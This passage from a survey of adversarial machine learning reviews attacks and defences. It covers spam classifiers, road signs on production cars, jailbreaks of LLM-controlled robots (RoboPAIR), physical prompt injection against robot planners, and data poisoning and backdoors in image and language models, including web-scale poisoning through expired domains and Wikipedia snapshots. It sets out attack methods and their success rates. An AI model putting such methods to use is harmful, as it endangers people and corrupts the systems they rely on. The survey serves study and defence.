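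These results are a weaker guide than AutoAttack scores to how a model would fare against a determined attacker. Some of the test sets, such as the blurred and restyled pictures, are the same for every model, whereas an attacker would search for the change that works best against a particular model. The 1,000-input example shows why a model can handle a thousand ordinary distortions and still fail on one computed to fool it.

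### Spam filters and content moderation

A filter that removes violent pictures or spam is a classifier, typically with the labels "allow" and "block", and an attacker wants it to label harmful material "allow". Zimmerli and colleagues cite content moderation as an example of the danger, because an altered image may pass the automatic filter while people can still see what it shows.

The image benchmarks have a narrower scope. They fix the pictures, the attacks and how much each picture may be changed, so that differences in score reflect the models rather than the testers' effort. Someone uploading a banned picture has no set limit on changes and can rotate it, crop it or add a border, as long as viewers still get the message. They can also choose which picture to upload, and may need only one to get through. But they usually see only whether the post stays up, and they may lose an account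 with each attempt. If a platform allowed 100 uploads a day, estimating a single full gradient with ZOO for a 299-by-299 image would take more than 14 years, while uploading ten rotated copies would take a few minutes.

*Tutorial on Adversarial Machine Learning*, a researcher's blog post, notes that black-box attacks either need many queries or rely on transfer from a substitute model. Those limits matter less if a company built its filter from an openly released model, because an attacker can use that model as a very good substitute.

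An attacker can get spam past a text filter by adding words to the message, leaving its sales pitch and link intact, although words can't be changed by small numerical amounts such as 0.02. Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which Howe and colleagues had turned language models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, into spam classifiers. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training messages with GCG, a method that uses gradients to choose the tokens it inserts, and then trained on a mixture of clean and attacked messages. Canale measured how much computing power it took to reduce GCG's success rate on test messages to 10 per cent while keeping accuracy on clean messages within two points of its starting value.

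All 16 training runs reached the target. The computing power required grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights, with a 95 per cent interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computing power for defensive training. The computing power used to train these models originally grows in proportion to their size, so the defence's requirement fell from about 0.3 per cent of the original amount for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest. This is much more encouraging than the image results, but the test was easier in one respect because GCG generated both the training attacks and the test attacks. When Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers against random tokens instead, GCG's success rate stayed at or above 15 per cent for every model size. The smaller models also went through more rounds of training than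 the larger ones, which may have inflated the computing power they used and made the trend look better than it was.

Zimmerli and colleagues summarise related work by Howe's team, which found that for a model of fixed size, extra computing power currently helps the attacker more than the defender. Larger models benefited more from defensive training, so the advantage may eventually shift towards the defender.

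## Physical tests with road signs, vehicles and robots

In the experiments described so far, the attacker edited the numbers that a classifier received. Someone attacking a car usually can't do that, but they can change what is in front of its camera. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties. The distance and angle change as the car approaches a sign, and the light varies. The attacker can alter the sign but not its background. A change too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera to record, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly.

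A change in light can undo an attack, as the four-pixel stop-sign image shows. After the attacker shifted each pixel by 0.1, the image's score was −0.2 and the classifier labelled it "other". If brighter light adds 0.1 to every pixel, the score rises by 0.4 to 0.2 and the label returns to "stop sign". The attacker must shift each pixel by more than 0.12 to fool the classifier in both kinds of light.

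### Optimising over viewing conditions

The usual solution is to compute one change that works on average over many conditions. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Eykholt's team used a version of it for road signs:

min over δ of λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t) ]

Each xᵢ is a photograph of the sign from a different distance or angle or in different light, and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. The mask M confines the change δ to the area that the stickers will cover. Tᵢ rotates and resizes the stickers to match the sign in each photograph. The first term keeps the change small, NPS (the non-printability score) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and the last term is the average loss for the label t over all the photographs.

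Athalye and colleagues simulated their viewing conditions entirely in software. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that a classifier classified their 3D-printed turtle as a rifle from most angles. Eykholt's team also used real photographs, since software may miss some physical effects.

The same approach can produce an adversarial patch, a printed area that may contain any pattern. The attacker is then limited by the size of the patch rather than by how much each pixel changes.

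### Glasses and stop signs

Face recognition was an early target. In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterns on eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for someone else. They mostly attacked systems whose workings they fully knew. Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face Is a Special Pair* (2016) reported success rates of up to 100 per cent against commercial-grade software. The wearer's pose, distance and lighting varied little, which made the task easier than fooling a camera in a moving car.

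For the stop-sign tests, Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers, one on American signs and one mainly on German signs. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed signs with a smartphone mounted on a car as it approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that the classifier labelled as the attackers' chosen speed-limit sign.

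| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary photographs | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

These experiments showed that a printed change to a sign can fool a classifier from a range of distances and angles. They did not involve a car that responded to signs, and the researchers had full access to both classifiers. The researchers also cropped the images by hand, so the classifiers never had to find the sign in a street scene. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the abstract stickers' success rate fell to 70 per cent on the American classifier and 60 per cent on the German one.

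A detector, unlike a classifier, has to locate the sign as well as name it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool the detectors then in common use. Eykholt's team responded with an improved attack that fooled a detector. Other researchers left the sign untouched and put an inconspicuous dotted sticker on the camera itself (*Adversarial camera stickers*, 2019).

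### Production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. Success against one system is weak evidence about others, so *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four recent car models from top-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

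The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including one from Eykholt's team, and computed each attack on two substitute models. They tested 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car. For each combination, they drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

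Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 in none, a success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent when they transferred the attacks between academic models. Those rates also did not reliably predict which attacks would work on the cars. Eykholt's attack, which had transferred in only 18.9 per cent of the original tests, was one of the two that succeeded, while an attack with a reported rate of 89.8 per cent failed on every car.

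Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of one car, which missed the stop sign every time either of two stickers was used. The other three cars resisted every attack, so the overall rate does not show the large difference in risk between owners.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap between academic and commercial results to a design they call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars stored the sign until they passed its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because one second of correct detection is enough for the car to store the sign.

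Suppose the approach has m periods, each just long enough to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability x. If the periods are independent, then

P(real sign stays hidden) = xᵐ
P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the chance of hiding a real sign is 3 per cent and the chance of making a fake one appear is 97 per cent. An academic test that averages over video frames would give 50 per cent for both. When the team applied a more detailed version of this calculation to Eykholt's attack on an academic model, the attack's success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent. The attack worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The calculation may underestimate the attack's success, since an attack that works in one period is probably more likely to work in the next.

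Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. One of the four cars did not store signs, yet all six attacks on it failed, and the only car that any attack fooled did store them. The commercial networks may have differed too much from the substitutes for the attacks to work. No digital test of a classifier would have revealed the memory, because it lies in the surrounding software, and finding such effects is a major reason to test whole cars.

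The samples are small. If an attack fails in all three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Wang and colleagues argue that each run contains many chances for detection, and that thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because it counts all sales of five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four. Many other studies skip road tests because of the cost. *AD²* (2026), for example, tested attacks on driving systems only in a simulator because covering many scenarios with a real vehicle would be expensive.

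### Agreement over time, maps and extra sensors

A car can combine many frames before it acts, which helps against attacks that work only occasionally. But more than 80 per cent of Eykholt's drive-by frames were misclassified, so a majority vote over them would have given the wrong answer. Storing past detections makes signs harder to hide but easier to fake. For one pair of attacks by the same research group, Wang and colleagues calculated average transfer rates of 12.4 per cent for hiding a stop sign and 64.2 per cent for faking one. They did not test the fake signs on the four cars.

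A car could use a map to identify a permanent stop sign that its camera misses, but the map would not include a sign put up that morning. The production-car tests provide no evidence for this defence, because no map could have contained the temporary signs on the car-park roof. The team found no evidence in websites or manuals that sign recognition used anything except a camera for 12 of the 13 brands that offer it.

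Extra sensors help most when a single attack can't fool all of them. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes black and white stripes that make camera-based systems misjudge the distance to an obstacle. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could in principle catch this error, but it can't check the wording on a sign.

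*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) reports that researchers in Munich attacked both lidar and cameras by putting tape over the sensors, which requires physical access to the car. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) cites a comparison in which the best existing defence only reduced the attack success rate to 66 per cent. It also quotes practitioners who complain that companies use different security tests, which makes their cars hard to compare.

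### Robots that take commands in words

Some robots use a language model as a planner, which turns a request into commands from a fixed list, such as "walk forward one metre". A person who can give the robot orders can therefore try to jailbreak it. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) automated such attempts with RoboPAIR. One language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request, a second judges the robot's response, and a third checks that the robot has the commands used in the response. The team tried seven harmful tasks five times each on three systems.

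| System | What counted as success | Direct request | Repeated with less context | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a driving model | A written plan for a dangerous manoeuvre | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o | The planner carried out the harmful task | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog with GPT-3.5 | The robot physically performed the action | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

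The Dolphins test produced only text, and no car moved. The tasks for the Go2 robot included entering a forbidden zone, blocking an emergency exit and walking into a person. An older attack designed for chatbots succeeded in only 17 of 35 attempts on the Go2, partly because it tended to elicit descriptions rather than usable commands.

The high success rates for simple rewording suggest a problem that better refusals may not solve. Walking forward and sitting down is harmless unless the robot has a bomb on its back, which the planner may have no way to detect. A verbal refusal also does not guarantee safety. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes models that decline a command but still generate the code to carry it out.

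The Go2 robot dog was still a target in 2026. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the Black Hat security conference, describes a demonstration in which someone got the robot to attack a person just by talking.

### Signs and patches aimed at robots

An outsider who can't give a robot orders may be able to put text in front of its camera. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, optimised both the wording and the appearance of signs over many images of a scene. One sign failed to make a driving model proceed towards pedestrians, but the same word worked in different colours. In simulation, success rates reached 95.5 per cent for misleading a drone that tracks objects, 81.8 per cent for the driving model and 72.8 per cent for a drone making an emergency landing. On a small real vehicle, the best rate was at least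 87 per cent. The attackers could query the target model and knew its system prompt. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that needs no queries and tests it on ten models in simulated and real settings.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put 20 different printed notes beside baskets of plastic fruit and vegetables. They gave photographs of the scene to three models and asked each to plan a robot arm's next move. The plan matched the attacker's aim in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes that imitated an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57 to 80 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

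Stating the sorting rule in the command made these two models more vulnerable, because some notes could then replace the rule. The study's 5,670 trials are less evidence than they seem, because each situation was repeated ten times with the models' randomness setting at zero, and no robot arm moved.

The same team tried three defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
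| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Software that covers text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering all text works well for a robot that sorts fruit but would be useless for one that has to read medicine labels. Samarakoon and colleagues also used the same notes with and without the defences, so they did not test an attacker who adapts to the defences.

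Other robots use vision-language-action models, which convert images and instructions directly into movements. These models are vulnerable to patches that contain no words. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), researchers placed an 18-centimetre printed square in view of a real arm's camera and ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, successes fell from 36 to 6 on one task and from 29 to 4 on the other. Steering a robot towards an action the attacker has chosen is harder than making it fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attempts this with a single patch optimised over many scenes.

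### Limits on what a robot can do

A limit on movement can prevent harm even after an attack on the model succeeds, provided the model can't remove the limit. The Go2 robot dog's commands included one that switched off obstacle avoidance. When Robey and colleagues got the model to use this command, the robot walked into whatever was in its path. The Jackal's planner had no such control over the lower-level software, but it could still use permitted movements to cause harm, for example by blocking an exit.

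*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) proposes RoboGuard, which checks each plan against safety rules that the designer sets in advance and produces a safe alternative. There is still little evidence from physical tests that such guardrails work. *RoboSafe* (2025) tested a similar system on a real robot arm, but with only two dangerous tasks, swinging a knife and throwing a wooden block. The guardrail stopped both tasks after the arm had picked up the object. Guardrails around the model also don't protect other parts of the system, and *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found weaknesses in robots' phone apps, network connections and firmware.

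Attackers can exploit even sound restrictions on an AI system's behaviour. Waymo's driverless taxis treat traffic cones as marking areas they must not enter, which is sensible near roadworks. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that a man in Denver has immobilised dozens of the taxis by blocking them with his car and putting cones around them.

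## Experiments with corrupted training data

In the experiments described so far, the attacker worked on a finished model. Poisoning changes what a model learns during training, so the attacker may not need to change the inputs it later receives. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit the competitor's messages, but can send email to people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data.

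### Flipped labels

Random label flipping, the simplest poisoning attack, requires no knowledge of the model. The attacker changes a randomly chosen fraction p of the training labels. Lin and colleagues note that this can reduce accuracy significantly, depending on the dataset, its size and p. Flipping labels in only one direction, such as from "spam" to "legitimate", does more harm than flipping them in both, because all the false examples train the classifier to make the same error.

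An attacker who knows the type of model can choose more effectively which labels to flip. In a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, the boundary between classes normally depends only on the training examples nearest to it. If the attacker flips the label of a distant example, that example ends up far on the wrong side, and the boundary shifts a long way.

The best possible choice of labels is the solution to a two-level problem:

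max over D′ of E(θ\*(D′)), where θ\*(D′) = argmin over θ of L(θ, D′)

D′ is the training set after the attacker has flipped a permitted number of labels, θ\* is the set of weights the developer gets by training on D′, and E is the resulting model's error rate on test examples. (Lin and colleagues' formula for E counts correct answers instead, so the attacker would have to minimise it.) To evaluate a set of flips, the attacker must first solve the developer's problem by training a model. With 1,000 labels and 10 flips, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to try.

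A greedy method makes it manageable to search for the most damaging set of labels to flip. The attacker flips one label, trains a model, records its accuracy and restores the label. After doing this for all 1,000 labels, they keep the flip that did the most damage and repeat the process with the other 999. Ten flips require 9,955 training runs, which is feasible for a small classifier. The method can miss the most damaging set, because two flips that do little separately may do a lot of damage together.

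### Correctly labelled poison

Anyone who rechecks the labels can find flipped ones, so Shafahi and colleagues designed poison that an honest annotator would label correctly. Their feature collision attack starts with a target image t, which the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and a base image b from another class. If the target is a fish and the base is a dog, the poison is

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂²

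Here f(x) is the list of numbers, or features, that the network's second-to-last layer computes from an image. The first term brings the poison's features closer to those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. A larger β makes the poison look more like the dog. Lin and colleagues describe β as the weight of the first term, which would reverse its effect. An annotator labels the poison "dog" because it looks like one. The model then learns to classify the fish's features as "dog", so it later misclassifies the unaltered picture of the fish as a dog.

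Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network someone else trained, freezes most of it and retrains only the last layer for a new task. They retrained the last layer of a well-known image classifier to tell dogs from fish, adding one poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones. They repeated this for 1,099 target images, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the poison.

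This perfect score depended on the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples. A linear layer with more weights than examples can usually fit them all, even a poisoned image of a dog that has the features of a fish. Fitting the poison turned the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, so the layer classified the fish with similar features as a dog. The attackers also knew the frozen layers exactly, which is realistic only when a developer builds on a public model.

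The attack worked much less well when the team retrained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network. A single poisoned image of a frog failed to make the network label an aeroplane as a frog. The attack exploits flaws in the early layers that give the poisoned image the features of an aeroplane, and retraining those layers on the image corrects the flaws. The image's features then move back among those of the other frogs, and the decision boundary hardly moves. The poisoned image is in effect an adversarial example with the correct label, so training on it is a small amount of adversarial training.

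To stop the network from separating the poison from the target, the team blended a faint copy of the target into 50 different base images, at an opacity of up to 30 per cent. This raised the success rate for getting birds classified as dogs to about 60 per cent. For aeroplanes and frogs, the rate was 53 per cent, or 70 per cent if the attackers picked aeroplanes that the network already classified with low confidence. Lin and colleagues note as a drawback that the target's outline is sometimes visible in the poisoned images.

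Polytope attacks are for attackers who don't know the victim's network. Feature collision transfers poorly between networks because it tries to match hundreds or thousands of feature values at once, and a second network computes different features. The convex polytope attack, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), instead surrounds the target with several poisons, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs:

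f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + … + c_k f(p_k), with every c ≥ 0 and all of them adding up to 1

Because the last layer's score is linear, if every poison falls on the "dog" side, any weighted average of them does too, including the target. The attacker computes the poisons on several substitute networks and hopes that the target will also lie among them in the victim's network. But the target often ends up near the edge of the region the poisons enclose, where a small difference between networks can leave it outside. The bullseye polytope attack therefore gives each of the k poisons the same weight, c = 1/k, which places the target at the centre. This transfers better and is faster, since the attacker no longer has to compute the weights.

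### Backdoors from contractors, downloads and participants

Feature collision affects one chosen image, while a backdoor affects any input that contains the trigger. To use a backdoor, however, the attacker must be able to add the trigger when the model is in use.

Lin and colleagues describe how a dishonest contractor can plant a backdoor by stamping a small pattern on some training images and changing their labels. The client's accuracy check does not reveal the backdoor because none of the test images contains the pattern. A backdoor in a downloaded model can survive retraining on clean images, since the person adapting the model may keep most of its layers, including those that respond to the pattern.

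In federated learning, a server averages the weight changes that participants propose. If there are 100 participants, averaging reduces one attacker's change to a hundredth of its size, so the attacker multiplies it by 100 before sending it. An oversized change might look suspicious, so a technique called constrain-and-scale also trains the attacker's model to stay similar to ordinary ones.

### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

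Developers train language models on far more text than anyone could check. Researchers used to measure poisoned documents as a percentage of this text, which suggested that large models would be hard to attack, because even 0.1 per cent of a huge dataset is a lot of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on 20 tokens of text per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

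The team randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones.

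With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data varied widely:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poison's share | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 95,000 |
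| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The largest model was trained on almost 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the corrupted data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, using poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German when it met a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot model, so that it would answer harmful questions only when they came with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to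 100,000 examples made little difference. In a similar test, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch languages more than 80 per cent of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, again regardless of the amount of clean data.

However, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80 per cent ranged from 20 to 90 when the team varied the learning rate (the size of the adjustments that a model makes in training). The poisoned examples were most effective when spread evenly through fine-tuning, and much less effective when they all came at the beginning.

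The study does not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. Its most harmful backdoor, which switched off refusals, came from fine-tuning data, which outsiders find harder to reach than the public web. In the models trained from scratch, the trigger only produced gibberish. The study tested for gibberish because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger, so researchers can only measure a trigger's effect on harmful output after later training. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, writes that earlier work found it harder to implant insecure code or get past safeguards than to produce gibberish. It remains unknown whether the same number of documents would be enough for those behaviours, or for models larger than 13 billion weights.

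### Getting poison into web-scale datasets

An attacker also has to get the documents into a training set. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined two ways to get documents included.

The first attack exploits the way many image datasets are distributed. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, their publishers release only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace its pictures, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will get the new ones. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 pictures, or 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a popular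 dataset of 408 million captioned images.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the domains and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own computers by replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, or about one in 400,000, and training a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60 per cent of cases. In a second test, the poison made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90 per cent of the time.

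The second method targets Wikipedia, which many language models learn from. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps any bad edit that is live when the page is copied. Each snapshot copies pages in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before its turn. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that at least 6.5 per cent of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would have survived into a snapshot. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. They made no edits, and they expect that blocked accounts and limits on editing would keep a real attack well below these rates. But an attacker who needs only 250 documents would need far less than 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia.

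These results show that the attacks were feasible, but not that anyone had carried them out. The team searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content. The only one they found belonged to a speculator who had replaced the images with an advertisement.

### Checks on where data comes from

A dataset's publisher can prevent the expired-domain attack by listing a cryptographic hash with each web address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel changes the code. The downloading software discards any picture whose code doesn't match the listed one. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets added hashes, but three released later did not include them.

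Checking images against their original hashes also rejects many harmless ones, because websites constantly resize and recompress their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 62 per cent of the surviving images, nearly all of them harmless. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more pictures, but an attacker could design poisoned images to match it.

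For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking snapshots of articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until volunteers have had time to correct it. On the English site, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Neither these measures nor hash checks suit a general crawl of the web, which has no editors and no trusted original to compare with. Hashes also can't detect data that was poisoned from the start, because they show only that a file hasn't changed since the publisher listed it.

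### Medical misinformation

An attacker may want a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone who asks, without the trigger that a backdoor needs. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from a US health agency, summarises an experiment by Alber, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine*. The team added false medical articles, written by a language model, to The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 articles in 24 hours. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8 per cent. TechSpot reports that, with the same share of false text, more than 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information.

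The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a model can pass such tests and still give dangerous advice on the topic the attacker chose. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, says the poison went into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. This appears to be a misunderstanding, because the researchers wrote only that an attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model "would require" 40,000 articles, costing under $100.

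They reached that figure by applying the same percentage to LLaMA 2's two trillion training tokens. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of articles might not have to grow with the dataset, in which case 2,000 could be enough. But their attack relies on a trigger phrase that clean text almost never contains, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents. False articles about vaccines compete with accurate ones, and a larger dataset contains more accurate ones. Nobody has yet shown whether a misinformation attack needs more articles as the dataset grows.

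Alber's team also built a defence that checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It compares medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from poisoned models. It works whatever caused the error, including an honest mistake in the training data. However, it can't check relationships that are missing from the database, and the catch rate doesn't measure how often it flags correct advice.

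### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poisoned data take effect, though developers might expect it to dilute the poison or at worst make no difference. They told a language model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that consisted of numbers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on only these examples never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

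Next, the researchers added number lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these clean examples, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training did not cause the effect.

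The effect occurred in three other settings:

| Poisoned examples | Unwanted behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete bird names, given to "Michael" | Answers in the style of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks, under an instruction that invites it | Harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Calls other patched digits 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

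Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, two possible causes of the hidden trait always occur together: the task (continuing number lists) and the trigger (the name Michael). Training tends to credit the task, because it is a much more prominent feature of the examples. The trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, which involves no number lists. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which rules the task out and leaves the trigger. In their model, the share of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

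L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1), but stays at 0.03 if the clean data is unrelated (q = 0). This roughly matches the German experiment, where replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate back to zero.

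Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text made little difference. This is compatible with Clarke and colleagues' result, because the models in the Souly study always saw a great deal of ordinary text without the trigger, which already provided the contrast. Both results imply that a low percentage of poisoned data is not reassuring. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, mostly with a fine-tuning method that adjusts few weights, and they don't know whether the effect occurs when developers train large models from scratch.

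The practical danger is that a developer might test a new batch of data by training a model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then mix it with clean data of the same kind. The authors suggest, but haven't tested, removing features that identify where examples came from, such as a supplier's template, so that those features can't serve as triggers.

### Filtering and outlier detection

The gibberish documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment should be fairly easy to filter out, because several hundred random tokens look nothing like ordinary prose. But a filter for strange text will also discard legitimate documents, since real data contains many harmless oddities. It will also miss much poisoned data that doesn't look strange, such as false medical articles that read like true ones. Similarly, a filter for German would find nothing in Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers. In *Automated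 Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Other defences examine how a trained network represents its training examples. Images with a backdoor trigger often have features that set them apart from other images with the same label, so a defender can remove the outliers and retrain the network. This should also work against feature collision in transfer learning, where, for example, a poisoned image is labelled as a dog but the network represents it like a fish.

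An attacker who controls training can adapt to this defence. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Tan and Shokri that penalises the model during training for any difference between its features for clean and triggered inputs. The model trains until a second network can no longer tell the two apart. The resulting backdoor evaded several detectors, including one that looks for outliers and one that removes suspicious neurons. The method requires control over how the model learns, so a dishonest contractor could use it, but someone who only plants pages on the web could not.

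### Certified training

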